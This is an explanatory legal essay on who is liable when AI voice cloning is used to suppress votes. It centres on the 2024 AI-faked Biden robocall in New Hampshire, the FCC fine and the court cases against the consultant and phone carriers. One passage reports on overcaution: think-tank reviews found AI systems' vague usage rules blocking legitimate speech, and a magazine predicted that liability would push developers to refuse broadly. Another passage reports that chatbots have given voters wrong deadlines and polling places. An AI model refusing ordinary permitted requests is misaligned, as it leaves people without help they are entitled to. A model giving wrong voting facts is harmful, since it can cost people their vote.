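# Liability for AI developers when their systems are used to suppress voting

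## AI-made messages that discourage voting, and who is behind them

Voter suppression is the effort to stop or discourage eligible people from voting. In the United States, people have long done this through leaflets, phone calls and online posts. Since 2024 they have also used artificial intelligence (AI), which can clone a politician's voice, fabricate a picture of a closed polling place or write false voting instructions in bulk. A suppressive message usually involves someone who thinks it up, a company whose software produces the words or the voice, and other companies that carry it to voters. American law treats these parties differently, and it is least clear about the company that built the software.

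### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received phone calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The message complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into the Republican primary ("What a bunch of malarkey") and told voters, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." It also claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. In fact, people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

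The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone networks, fined the man who organised the calls. Its investigators counted 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. Recipients saw a familiar New Hampshire number because the caller ID had been faked, a practice known as spoofing. Fortune (2024) reported that the number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Confused voters began calling Sullivan during dinner because the recording also gave her number as the one to ring for removal from the list.

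Steve Kramer organised the calls. He was a political consultant who had done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, Biden's rival for the nomination, but he said that the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls. He wrote the script, put in "malarkey" because it was a Biden catchphrase, found Sullivan's number in a campaign-finance filing, and supplied the list of voters and the time of the calls. He later said he had wanted to "wake up the whole country" to the danger of AI in politics (Fortune, 2024), which is hard to reconcile with his conduct at the time. The morning after the calls, he texted the man who had made the audio a link to the news and the word "shhhhhhh". According to that man, Kramer also said that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

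Paul Carpenter, a magician living in New Orleans, made the audio and took his story to NBC News a month later. He admitted making the recording but denied sending it out, according to the NBC report, which is archived in the AI Incident Database. Making it took under 20 minutes and cost $1 in software, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*. FCC documents support the outline of this account. They show that Kramer emailed the script at 8:57 on Saturday morning, Carpenter sent back two versions of the audio at 10:13, and Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

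It is less certain what Carpenter knew. In Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), he said he had thought Kramer worked for Biden and wanted to spare the candidate a trip to the studio. The script urged Biden's own supporters to stay home, which should have seemed odd, but Kramer also said that Carpenter "had no knowledge of how I was going to use it."

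Carpenter used a website run by ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells voice-cloning software. The first public evidence for this came two days after the primary, when the chief executive of the forensic firm Pindrop published Balasubramaniyan (2024), *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*. According to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, Pindrop's researchers removed noise and silence, cut the recording into 155 slices of a quarter of a second, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. ElevenLabs' own detection tool had at first put the chance that its software made the call at 2%, because a phone recording loses much of the detail in the original file. On Pindrop's cleaned-up copy, the same tool reported an 84% match. Carpenter's demonstration for NBC also supported the finding, which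 the FCC adopted.

ElevenLabs told Bloomberg that it could not comment on specific incidents and that it took misuse "extremely seriously". An unnamed person familiar with the matter said the company had traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account. ElevenLabs' rules at the time allowed clones of politicians' voices if listeners would clearly take them as parody, and the company required a credit card for voice cloning. It could therefore identify the customer afterwards, but nothing in the public record suggests that it knew of the audio before the calls went out.

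To reach voters, Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put many of them onto the public network. Lingo said it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules.

### Who does what

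Four roles recur in arguments about liability. The *user* is the person who has an AI system make the content and decides what to do with it. In New Hampshire that was Kramer, although he paid Carpenter to operate the software rather than using it himself. The *developer* is the company that builds the AI model or voice-cloning system, and the *deployer* is the company or campaign that runs a service built on such a model for others to use. ElevenLabs was both, since it built the voice system and ran the website. The *distributor* carries the message to voters, as Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo did.

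The developer and the deployer of an AI system are often different organisations. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes how some candidates in the 2026 campaign had bots imitate their manner in text exchanges with voters. A campaign that does this is a deployer, and may have played no part in building the underlying model. If the bot gives a voter the wrong polling place, a court would have to consider whether the fault lay in the campaign's set-up or in the model.

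In the New Hampshire case, the League of Women Voters, a civic group that registers and informs voters, and three people who had received the call sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) lists the defendants as Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. Neither Carpenter nor ElevenLabs, the company whose software made the voice, is among them, so the best-documented American case of AI voter suppression has no ruling on the developer's liability.

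### False instructions, threats and discouragement

The robocall was the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting, according to *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), a brief from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on elections. The tactics are much older than the technology, and they differ from one another in ways that matter legally.

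False voting instructions give people the wrong date, place or method. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls announced that voting would take place a day later. The online influencer Douglass Mackey circulated a fake Hillary Clinton advertisement inviting Black voters to "Vote from Home", although voting by phone or online is not possible. Such lies can keep even determined voters from casting a ballot.

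Threats discourage voting by making people afraid of what will happen if they turn up. In 2018 and 2020, false posts aimed at Latino communities claimed that immigration officers were patrolling polling places. Other messages have warned eligible voters that they could be arrested.

Messages that discourage voting try to persuade people that voting is pointless, or that staying home is the smarter protest, without misstating the voting rules. Russian operatives did this in 2016 when they urged Black Americans to boycott the election. Discouragement is the hardest of these tactics for the law to reach, because a sincere activist may also call for a boycott, and American courts protect political persuasion.

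The New Hampshire call falls under several headings. It mostly discourages voting, in the voice of a trusted leader. But the FCC also read "save your vote" as falsely implying that a person could not vote in both elections, and the court accepted the plaintiffs' argument that the call could amount to attempted intimidation. AI makes messages for all of these tactics cheaper to produce and gives them a convincing messenger. In its brief, the Brennan Center also anticipates faked emergencies at polling places and imitation election websites.

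### What happened in 2026

Most of the political deepfakes (convincing but fabricated recordings or images) that reporters described in 2026 were attack ads, which try to change whom people vote for rather than whether they vote. By late October, journalists and researchers had identified more than 200 AI-made commercials, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting such ads over the cycle, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of them, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The ads may have had little effect. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) lists James Talarico among the most deepfaked candidates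 of the year, and he won the Texas Senate race.

Complaints about attack ads come from the candidates in them. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes a cease-and-desist letter from Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate in Wisconsin, whose opponent had posted a video in which an AI-generated Cooke promised corruption. In Texas, a candidate filed a criminal complaint under the state's deepfake law. About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, and at least 28 of those require a disclosure on AI-made content. But many of these laws target damage to a candidate's reputation, so they may not cover a fake notice that gives the wrong election date and mentions no candidate.

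News searches through early December 2026 found no documented AI-made voter-suppression messages in the November midterms. This is weak evidence that none circulated, because the searches did not cover fake pictures of polling places or faked videos of election officials, and messages in private chat groups might never reach a reporter.

The means to make such messages were available. In October the FBI warned that criminals were cloning candidates' voices and setting up fake voter-registration pages (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). The motive was theft, but people who "register" on a fake page may find on election day that they are not registered. The same month, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described Brennan Center tests in which popular chatbots resisted election conspiracy theories,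 but most could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own.

The FCC might also remove the legal barrier to another call like the one in New Hampshire. Callers need a person's prior consent before they send an AI-voiced call to a cellphone, and the advocacy group Club for Growth has asked the FCC to waive that requirement for political calls. Rouzer (2026), writing for a consumer-law group, argues against the petition in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*.

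### When nobody means harm

A voter who asks a chatbot for the registration deadline and gets the wrong date may register too late to vote. The chatbot's answer is not a suppressive message as defined above, because nobody wrote a deceptive script. The day before the 2026 election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had already warned that they could give incorrect poll locations, deadlines and requirements, according to *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026).

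*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit that found most answers on voting logistics to be 92 to 95% accurate. Two dozen civil-society groups want to remove the risk of wrong answers altogether. Their June 2026 letter, *A Call to Tech Companies* (Verified Voting, 2026), asked companies to have chatbots decline questions about when, where and how to vote and send people to official election pages.

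When an AI system misinforms a voter by mistake, the user is the victim and no robocall firm or phone carrier is involved. That leaves only the developer and the deployer to blame, and the deployer will sometimes be a campaign. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warned that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign does not endorse.

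### The legal terms

Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong, and the kind of liability determines who enforces it and how much they must prove. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the penalty can include prison. In a civil case, an injured person, or sometimes the government, sues for money or for an order to stop, and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. In a regulatory case, an agency enforces the statutes and rules it is responsible for, often by fining the offender.

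Kramer was acquitted of the criminal charges, but the FCC fined him $6 million, and a magistrate judge recommended judgment against him in the civil suit, which he ignored. The judge saw no conflict with the acquittal because the civil claims arose under different statutes and had a lower burden of proof.

Whether a law requires intent matters as much as the burden of proof. The federal ban on spoofing applies only to callers who mean to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. They do not have to succeed, which helped the FCC's theory of the case because the three voters who sued had all recognised the fake and voted. Other rules do not require intent. Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and some product claims do not depend on fault at all. Developers will rarely share the user's purpose, so they will usually not be liable under a law that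 requires intent.

Four bodies of law come up repeatedly. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people over voting, or attempting to do so. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the FCC ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-cloned voices. Section 230, a federal law of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Product liability, which is mostly state law, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, including those with a design that makes them unreasonably dangerous (a design defect).

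## The view that only the person behind the message should be liable

The narrowest view of liability is that only the person who set out to deceive the voters should pay. On this view Kramer wronged the people he called and ElevenLabs did not, because only Kramer meant to keep anyone from voting. Most of the arguments for it come from free-speech scholars and libertarians, who usually write about AI regulation in general, so applying their arguments to a faked robocall takes a little interpretation.

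### The argument from intent

The same recording can be lawful or unlawful depending on what someone does with it. The two audio files had harmed nobody when Carpenter emailed them to Kramer on that Saturday morning. If Kramer had played them to reporters to show how easily anyone could fake the president's voice, he would have given the warning he later said he intended, and probably broken none of the laws he went on to face in court. The wrong began when he sent the recording to thousands of Democrats under another person's phone number.

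Unlike the sender, the developer sells a tool with many lawful uses. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compare generative AI to the printing press and the camera. They quote the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who wrote that such tools make it "easier to speak", and conclude that regulators should address only "real, direct, and imminent harms". That principle covers more than who pays damages, but it favors holding the sender liable. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or true threats, so the government can punish a person who commits them without restricting the tool. Even the FCC, in the order that fined Kramer, wrote that AI "can be beneficial" and objected to "the manner in which Kramer used it".

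The comparison with a camera is weaker for a company that runs voice-cloning software on its own servers, because the company receives every script, while a camera maker never sees the photographs. Kramer's script named the New Hampshire primary and told people that their votes would not matter that Tuesday. The comparison fits better when a developer publishes software for others to run on their own machines.

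Supporters of sender-only liability reply that companies screening scripts for bad purposes is exactly what they fear. A filter can't reliably identify the purpose of a request from its wording. A request for a recording that tells Democrats to stay home on Tuesday might come from a fraudster, a satirist, an activist organising a boycott, or a civic group that wants to teach volunteers what the New Hampshire call sounded like. A company liable for the fraudster's message would have good reason to refuse all of them, since it earns very little from any one request and could lose a great deal. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, made a commercial version of this argument against a Senate bill that would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. It predicted that developers would spend their time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools".

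There is some evidence that AI companies refuse too many requests. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues report that their think tank reviewed six leading AI systems in February 2024 and found usage rules so broad and vague that they often blocked legitimate speech. When it repeated the review in April 2025, some of the models had become more open. But the companies wrote those restrictive rules before any court had held a developer liable for voter suppression, and some of them later relaxed even though the law on that point had not changed. So liability is not the only thing that makes companies cautious, and the reviews cannot show how much more cautious it would make them.

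American courts have not settled whether an AI system's output counts as speech. In a 2025 ruling in a suit against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, federal judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. The uncertainty matters less in a case like Kramer's, where a person wrote the whole script, because the sender-only view can rest on that person's rights and duties whether or not AI output is speech.

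Finally, supporters of this view argue that existing law already applies to the wrongdoer. Between them, the FCC, New Hampshire's prosecutors and the League of Women Voters used seven statutes against Kramer, none of them written for AI. His case is a favourable test for the view because he admitted everything except a bad motive.

### The fine for a false phone number

The FCC imposed its $6 million penalty under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans harmful spoofing. Kramer violated the act by faking the caller ID number rather than by cloning the president's voice. The FCC noted that a violation does not depend on what the caller says, although a cloned voice can help prove what the caller intended. The FCC could have brought much the same case if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

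To decide whether Kramer meant to defraud, the FCC asked whether he had knowingly made a false statement about something important in order to deceive. This is the ordinary legal definition of fraud, without the requirement that the victim act on the lie. The FCC found that the message falsely suggested that Biden had recorded it, that voting in January would use up a person's vote for November, and that calling Kathy Sullivan's number would take people off Kramer's list. It also found that he had meant to harm Sullivan through the return calls.

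Much of the proof came from Kramer himself. He told investigators he had wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call, and said, "I don't do anything by accident."

The FCC set a base penalty of $1,000 a call and doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. It applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, out of 9,581, for a total of $6 million. The maximum at the time was $14,067 per violation, so Kramer was fined about a seventh of the top rate for about a third of the calls. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received notice of the proposed fine, but he never contested it.

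### The acquittal

The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 residents who had received the call. It first brought the charges in four counties, but by the time of the trial in Belknap County in June 2025 there were 11 of each, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to one.

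On the stand Kramer repeated that the calls were a warning about AI, his "one good deed" of the year. In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Ramer (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Kramer's lawyers also argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply. They called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had stripped New Hampshire of its early place in the calendar and had not sanctioned the vote. They also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot. The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts.

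Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which argument persuaded this one. The claim about a good deed had a little support in the record, since Kramer told investigators that he picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts. But he said nothing in public for five weeks, until Carpenter told his story to NBC.

The verdict is a problem for the view that existing law is enough. If liability depends on the sender's state of mind, the sender can always offer another account of it, and a prosecutor has to disprove that account beyond a reasonable doubt. The technical defences are a smaller problem for the view that only the sender should be liable. They pointed to possible gaps in two state statutes. New Hampshire's legislature could close these gaps without involving the company that made the voice, by defining "election" to include any primary the state runs and "candidate" to include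 anyone voters can write in.

### The civil judgment

The acquittal did not stop the League and the three voters from pursuing their civil claims, because those need less proof than a criminal charge. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, of the federal district court in New Hampshire, relied on earlier appeals-court decisions, under one of which an acquittal is generally inadmissible in a civil case about the same incident.

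Liability under the civil statutes also depended on different facts. The TCPA claim depended on whether people had agreed to receive a call in an artificial voice, regardless of the standing of the primary. One of the two state laws in the suit requires a recorded political message to identify who is behind it and who is paying. The other forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a call that contains information about a candidate or party. It did not matter under either law whether the recording mentioned Biden by name. Kramer had not dialled any of the numbers himself, but Saint-Marc found him responsible for the calls under the TCPA because Voice Broadcasting and Life had acted as his agents.

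He took no part in the case. The plaintiffs described apparent efforts to avoid the court papers, and he skipped the hearing in September 2025. When a defendant defaults by not answering, the court treats the complaint's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they amount to a violation. Saint-Marc concluded that they did on all four claims, including the one under Section 11(b), where she accepted that the call had been an attempt at coercion. The district judge, Steven McAuliffe, approved her recommendation in his *Order* (2025) on November 20, 2025, noting that nobody had objected.

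The damages were small. The TCPA provides $500 for a violation and each of the two state laws provides $1,000, so each voter started with $2,500. If the violation was wilful or knowing, the court may triple the TCPA sum, and it must at least double the state sums and may triple them. Saint-Marc relied on the FCC's findings about Kramer's state of mind and tripled everything, which gave each of the three voters $7,500, or $22,500 in total. The League got no damages.

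These statutory damages do not require proof of loss, so three people who recognized the fake and voted anyway could collect them. The total also grows with the number of plaintiffs. If each of the 9,581 calls had led to the same award, Kramer would have owed about $72 million. A law that held only the sender liable could therefore threaten very large damages, provided that enough voters sued and the sender had the money.

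The court also issued a permanent injunction, an order that forbids future conduct. The plaintiffs had asked for a general command that Kramer obey the statutes he had broken. Saint-Marc refused, because a person under an injunction must be able to tell from the order itself which acts it forbids. She listed five things that he may not do anywhere in the United States:

- run a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign that makes, or tries to make, registered voters afraid or reluctant to vote;
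- use an autodialler for election calls that carry a convincingly faked recording of someone who has not consented;
- cause a false caller ID to appear on election calls;
- deliver a recorded political message that does not say, within 30 seconds, whom it is for and who paid;
- misrepresent the origin of a call about a candidate or party.

All five concern phone calls, so Kramer would not breach the order by posting a faked video of a candidate online. The order binds only him and those who act with him.

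The League of Women Voters called the ruling a "critical precedent". It is useful to plaintiffs but weak as precedent because no defendant was contesting the case by the end, a district court's decision does not bind other courts, and Saint-Marc assumed without deciding that private parties may sue under Section 11(b).

### What Kramer has paid

A few days later, Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay the $22,500 and had also refused to pay the FCC. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said they would consider further action if he did not pay. News searches through early December 2026 found no sign that he has paid either sum, though a payment to three private citizens might not be reported.

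The voters can enforce their $22,500 court judgment by asking a court to seize property or garnish income, but the $6 million FCC fine is not yet an enforceable debt. In the US Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), two phone companies argued that the FCC had violated their right to a jury trial by fining them $57 million and $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. They lost, eight justices to one, because the FCC's orders don't compel anyone to pay. An FCC fine of this type accrues no interest, and the agency cannot hold an unpaid one against the person in later proceedings. Only the Justice Department can turn it into a debt. It "may—but need not" sue within five years, and if it does, a jury can consider the facts afresh, regardless of the FCC's findings.

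The FCC used the same kind of notice against Kramer, so he is in the position the ruling describes and loses nothing by waiting to be sued. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the agency referred his unpaid fine to the Justice Department on December 3, 2024. Two years later the searches found no suit against him, and the department has until September 2029 to bring one. If it does, it will have to prove Kramer's intentions to a second jury, this time by the lower civil standard.

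Suing to collect a fine can work. In January 2021 the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9,918,000 for spoofed robocalls, more than 2,000 of which had gone to residents of Charlottesville, Virginia, during a murder prosecution there. The Justice Department sued him that September and asked the court in October 2023 to rule without a trial. It later announced that it had won the full amount and an injunction. The judgment came more than two and a half years after the fine, and it does not guarantee payment.

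Rhodes is one of ten robocall and spoofing cases that the FCC lists as referred for non-payment since 2018. Another concerns John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, political operatives whose robocalls in 2020 tried to frighten people out of voting by mail. In 2024 the government collected nothing for violations of the federal robocall and spoofing law. *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that if the Justice Department declines to sue, the fine is "effectively unenforceable". One of its writers, Loyaan Egal, ran the FCC's Enforcement Bureau when it investigated Kramer.

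### Senders who cannot or will not pay

Critics of the sender-only view say that it fails in practice because the people who send suppressive messages are often out of reach. Some are judgment-proof, meaning they have no money to pay damages, and others are anonymous or live abroad. A penalty that senders never expect to pay will not deter them, and it does not help the voters.

Kramer is a weak example of someone who cannot pay. He owned a political consulting firm, and he has said that he will not pay without claiming that he is unable to. The FCC considers a person's ability to pay when it sets a fine, but Kramer gave it no evidence about his.

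Kramer expected to be anonymous, but phone companies keep records. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo, and the companies' answers led from there back to Kramer. By February 6, sixteen days after the calls, the FCC had sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter. A false notice forwarded through private chat groups leaves no such records. Senders can also hide when they use paper mail. Days before the 2026 election, New Hampshire voters received mailers that attacked one Senate candidate or promoted another without the required statement of who had paid for them. NHPR's *NH Attorney General orders firms to stop anonymous political mailers* (2026) reported that the attorney general ordered firms to stop.

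Penalties are hardest to enforce against foreign senders. The FCC referred its fine against a group of companies led by Sumco Panama to the Justice Department in September 2023 and lists it as unpaid. An American court would have even less power over operatives working for a foreign government, like the Russians who urged Black Americans to boycott the 2016 election.

Supporters of the view reply that this calls for better enforcement, not a different defendant. They argue that a wrongdoer's inability to pay does not make someone else responsible. When a reckless driver has no insurance, courts do not make the carmaker pay; states require drivers to carry insurance. Legislators could similarly require bulk political callers to prove their identity and post a bond before a campaign begins, and the Justice Department could sue promptly over unpaid fines.

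This reply seems right in Kramer's case. The government knows who he is and has his admissions, and the federal court has already ruled against him. If the Justice Department has not sued him, it is hard to see why that should make ElevenLabs liable. But when a voter misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date, nobody intended to mislead the voter. If only a person with a bad purpose can be liable, the voter bears the loss.

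The view is also harder to defend when the sender is abroad, because better enforcement then tends to mean pursuing someone else. In April 2026, according to the law firm Roth Jackson, the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam Telecommunications, a company that brings foreign calls onto American networks. The FCC alleged that Voxbeam had accepted traffic from Axfone, a foreign provider missing from the register the agency uses to police robocalls. A defender of sender-only liability could accept that case because Voxbeam allegedly broke a rule that applied to it directly. But the rule governs whose calls a company may carry, and a company can break it without intending to deceive anyone.

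## The view that companies that knowingly help should share liability

Kramer relied on Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo to reach thousands of voters. In a court filing, the League of Women Voters (2024) argued that the phone companies' involvement made them liable too.

On this view, a company's liability depends on how much it knew about the wrongdoing and how much it contributed to it. For example, a person who knows about a planned burglary and holds the ladder has taken part in it, while a person who unknowingly lent the ladder has not. Companies whose ordinary products are merely used in a crime would not be liable, so the test could cover Voice Broadcasting but not the firm that made the voters' telephones.

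Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation (2024) asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that the plaintiffs wanted to hold them responsible for the conduct of Kramer, whom the complaint itself called the "architect" of the "scheme". Judge McAuliffe refused on March 26, 2025. His order in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* is the best authority for making a company pay for helping to spread an AI-made message meant to suppress votes, but it is preliminary. At that stage, as after a default, a judge takes the allegations as true and decides only whether they state a plausible claim, and the companies had not yet had a chance to disprove them.

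### Who "initiates" a call

The TCPA makes it unlawful to "initiate" a call to a home line in an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's prior consent, unless an exemption applies. Congress did not define "initiate", and the two companies said they had not initiated the calls.

McAuliffe relied on two FCC rulings. In 2013, in a matter involving the satellite-television company Dish Network, the agency said that a company initiates a call when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call", but generally not when it has only "some role, however minor, in the causal chain". In 2015 the FCC added that someone who does not physically place a call can still be "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" that the law should treat them as having initiated it. Courts decide this by considering all the circumstances, including whether a company wilfully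 enabled fraudulent spoofing or knowingly let clients use its calling platform for unlawful purposes.

The judge assumed, without deciding, that neither company had physically initiated the calls. He added in a footnote that this might prove wrong, since the FCC had written that Voice Broadcasting "had initiated 9,581 calls" with Life's equipment. He held that even if neither company had initiated the calls, they could be liable depending on what they knew about the scheme and how involved they were in it.

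Courts had taken a similar view in earlier cases. A federal court in Wisconsin wrote that a provider of automatic dialling "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". In West Virginia, a court let a claim proceed against two internet-phone companies that allegedly knew about illegal robocalls, could have stopped them and did not. In Florida, a court also refused to dismiss the state attorney general's case against Smartbiz, a carrier that had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls on its network and had kept connecting them.

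McAuliffe's reasoning is weaker where it also relies on the FCC's view that, under ordinary agency law, a seller may be liable for calls that a telemarketer places on its behalf. Agency law makes the person who gives instructions liable for the acts of those who carry them out. Kramer gave the instructions here, so agency law explains why he was liable for the companies' dialling, but not why they would be liable for his message. The plaintiffs needed the 2015 test to hold the companies liable for the message.

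### What the two companies allegedly did

According to the complaint, besides dialling numbers, Voice Broadcasting advertised help with creating "a powerfully persuasive set of recorded phone messages" and used spoofing technology to hide its clients' identities. Kramer told it to show Kathy Sullivan's number as the caller ID.

The most damaging allegation was that Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a sentence to the end of the recording. The company had noticed that the message gave people no way to opt out of future calls. With Kramer's permission, it added a sentence in a different voice telling them to call Sullivan's number. The companies had argued that nobody had plausibly alleged they knew what the message said. McAuliffe replied that Voice Broadcasting evidently knew, because it had suggested a new ending.

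That inference is fair but limited, because Voice Broadcasting's staff may have played the recording without realising that the voice was fake or that Sullivan had not agreed to the use of her number. The company could have said so at trial, and a jury would have had to decide whether to believe it.

The case against Life was weaker. It supplied the communications service that ran Voice Broadcasting's platform, and the complaint alleged that authorities had cited it before for breaking robocall rules. The order mentions no allegation that anyone at Life had heard the message. But a man named Walter Monk allegedly controlled both companies, and the plaintiffs called Life the "alter ego" of Voice Broadcasting, meaning that the two were separate only on paper. The judge discussed them together throughout. Like Life, an AI developer often supplies technology for another company's service, but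 the two companies rarely have the same owner, so a court would have to ask what the developer itself knew.

Kozol describes a notice in which state attorneys general warned Life that they might take further action if it continued to originate similar calls. Life would therefore find it harder to claim ignorance a second time.

Some statutes include an explicit knowledge test. New Hampshire's law on misleading campaign calls covers anyone who fakes a caller ID or makes a call knowing that someone else has faked it. Judge McAuliffe let that claim proceed along with the others, including the claim under Section 11(b). *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025), a post on the trade blog TCPAWorld, said the facts were more than enough to justify holding the companies accountable. The judge didn't go that far, and left the question for trial or a later ruling on the evidence. The day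 after that ruling, according to the case history in Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, the court denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the companies while the case went on.

### Why the exemption for political calls failed

The companies also argued that the TCPA permits political calls. The argument had some merit, because the FCC lets callers play prerecorded political messages to landlines without consent, and the three voters had all received the call on landlines. McAuliffe did not decide whether a call that faked Biden's voice could qualify for this exemption, because even an exempt call must offer a working way to opt out.

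The rules require the message to explain an automated opt-out system within two seconds of identifying the caller. The listener must be able to operate it by voice or by pressing a key, and it must add the listener's number to a do-not-call list and end the call immediately. A voicemail message must include a toll-free number that leads to the same system. Kramer's recording sent people to Sullivan's personal phone. It also told them to press two, but the judge did not discuss whether pressing two did anything and thought that "little more need be said".

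The sentence that Voice Broadcasting had suggested was the best evidence that the companies knew what the message said, and it was also the reason they lost the exemption.

This part of the ruling might not apply to a more careful sender. A call to landlines that named its sponsor and had a working opt-out might be lawful under the TCPA even if it used a cloned voice to discourage voting. The act protects people from unwanted calls, whether or not the calls are truthful.

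### Lingo's defence

Lingo was further removed from Kramer than the other companies were, and it emphasized this in a brief opposing an injunction (Lingo Telecom, 2024). It described itself as a telephone company that "did not know—and could not have known" what the calls contained or why anyone had placed them. It said it had dropped Life as a customer as soon as it learned of the calls, and it claimed immunity under Section 230.

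The defence is persuasive for phone carriers because federal wiretap law, which the brief cites, limits when carriers may listen to their customers' calls. A voice-cloning service would find the defence harder to use, since it receives every script.

The FCC's case against Lingo concerned how the company labeled the calls, not their content. Under a system known as STIR/SHAKEN, American carriers must attach a digital label to calls to help show whether the caller ID is genuine. With the highest label, an A-level attestation, a carrier vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. Lingo gave that label to Life's calls without verifying any link between Life and Sullivan's number. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty in May 2024, and in August Lingo settled, agreeing to pay $1 million and adopt a compliance plan.

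The Lingo case is good evidence for widening liability beyond the sender. Kramer ignored the FCC, but Lingo needed the agency's goodwill to stay in business and settled within three months. The case is weaker evidence for making liability depend on knowledge, since Lingo broke a rule that applied whether or not it knew anything about Kramer.

The civil suit never tested Lingo's defence. On the day McAuliffe ruled against the other two companies, the League of Women Voters and Lingo Telecom filed a *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), which permanently ended the claims against Lingo, with neither side paying the other's costs. The remaining terms are confidential, according to Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group whose lawyers helped represent the plaintiffs.

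State governments are pursuing another carrier, Avid Telecom, on a broader theory. Forty-nine attorneys general sued it in 2023 for "initiating and facilitating" billions of illegal robocalls. The Arizona Attorney General's Office reports in *Court Rejects Avid Telecom's Attempts to Dismiss Illegal Robocalls Case* that a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the suit.

### What the other two companies agreed to

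Life and Voice Broadcasting settled two months after losing their motion. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters in violation of Section 11(b)". This acknowledgment concerns Kramer's message, not their own conduct. The judgment awards no damages, and each side paid its own lawyers.

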